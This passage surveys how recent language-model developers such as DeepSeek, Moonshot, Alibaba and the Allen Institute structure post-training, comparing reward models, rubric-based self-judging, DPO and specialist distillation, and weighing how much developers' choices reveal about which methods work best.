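Training for DeepSeek's R1 model (2025) ended with reinforcement learning that combined checkable problems with reward models for general preferences. Lambert reports that Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models followed a similar recipe. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system with no conventional reward model. For tasks that a program can't check, the policy judges responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek's stated reasons are that this judge needs little human annotation, where ordinary reward models need a lot, and that the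 policy's reasoning makes its scores more robust. The design also avoids holding a separate judge in memory. Ziegler and colleagues tried without success in 2019 to make one network both write and judge.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI has taken the same approach with its Kimi models. According to Nain's (2025) summary, *Kimi K2*, the developers combined checkable rewards with the model's own rubric-based critiques to train K2. For K3, released in 2026, they began with supervised fine-tuning, then trained nine separate specialists with reinforcement learning and distilled their skills into one model. DeepSeek-V4's developers did the same with more than ten specialists.

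| Model | Judge for open-ended responses | Direct loss | Order of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 | Reward model, used as a filter | DPO | Supervised, then DPO, over six rounds |
| Olmo 3 | Mostly a rule or GPT-4.1, for the DPO pairs | DPO | Supervised, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Qwen 3, larger models | Reward models, if they followed R1 closely | None in R1's recipe | Supervised and reinforcement learning, alternating |
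| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy, with rubrics | None described | Specialists, then distillation |
| Kimi | The policy, with rubrics (K2) | None described | Specialists, then distillation (K3) |

Timbers says in the recipe review that DPO began to disappear from the leading recipes after R1, though Olmo 3 is an exception, and that other developers now use preferences as part of the reward for reinforcement learning.

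A smaller developer can also use an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an open recipe that trains against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, with no new human labels. This avoids training a reward model but limits which prompts the policy can train on. The Skywork model couldn't consistently score the policy's responses to one dataset of broad and complex instructions, so the final run used simpler prompts from Anthropic's dialogue data.

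The companies with the strongest closed models disclose much less. In 2022, OpenAI described the whole process for InstructGPT, including the number of prompts at each stage. Lambert writes that by 2026, models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, but their developers haven't released full details. Outsiders don't know the order of the stages, how much human preference data the developers use, or whether a learned reward model still supplies part of the reward. Lambert guesses that some human preference data remains but that synthetic data has a much bigger role.

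### How much these choices prove

A developer's choice of method is weak evidence of the method's quality, as the Allen Institute's history shows. In June 2024 its researchers found that PPO gave slightly better results than DPO. Tülu 3 used DPO five months later, and so did Olmo 3 in 2025. Ivison and Lambert worked on both the comparison and Olmo 3, so they knew about PPO's advantage. Lambert says Olmo 3 was already pushing the limits of what the institute could organise, and that the size of a team strongly influences how complicated its recipe can be.

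Existing infrastructure can explain the later move away from DPO just as well. A company that trains reasoning models already has systems that generate and score huge numbers of responses. Adding a judge's score to that process takes little extra work, while DPO would be a separate stage with its own data. Lambert predicted that investment in reasoning would bring preference training back to reinforcement learning.

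Developers also copy one another, so the five recipes aren't all independent tests. The Allen Institute applied the Tülu 3 recipe to OLMo 2 a month later with little change, and Alibaba and Xiaomi both followed R1.

DeepSeek's switch to a different kind of judge is more informative than most of these choices. The company already had reward models and the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, so neither habit nor the cost of building a new system favoured the switch. But saving human annotation did favour it, and DeepSeek's account gives no scores comparing the two kinds of judge directly.
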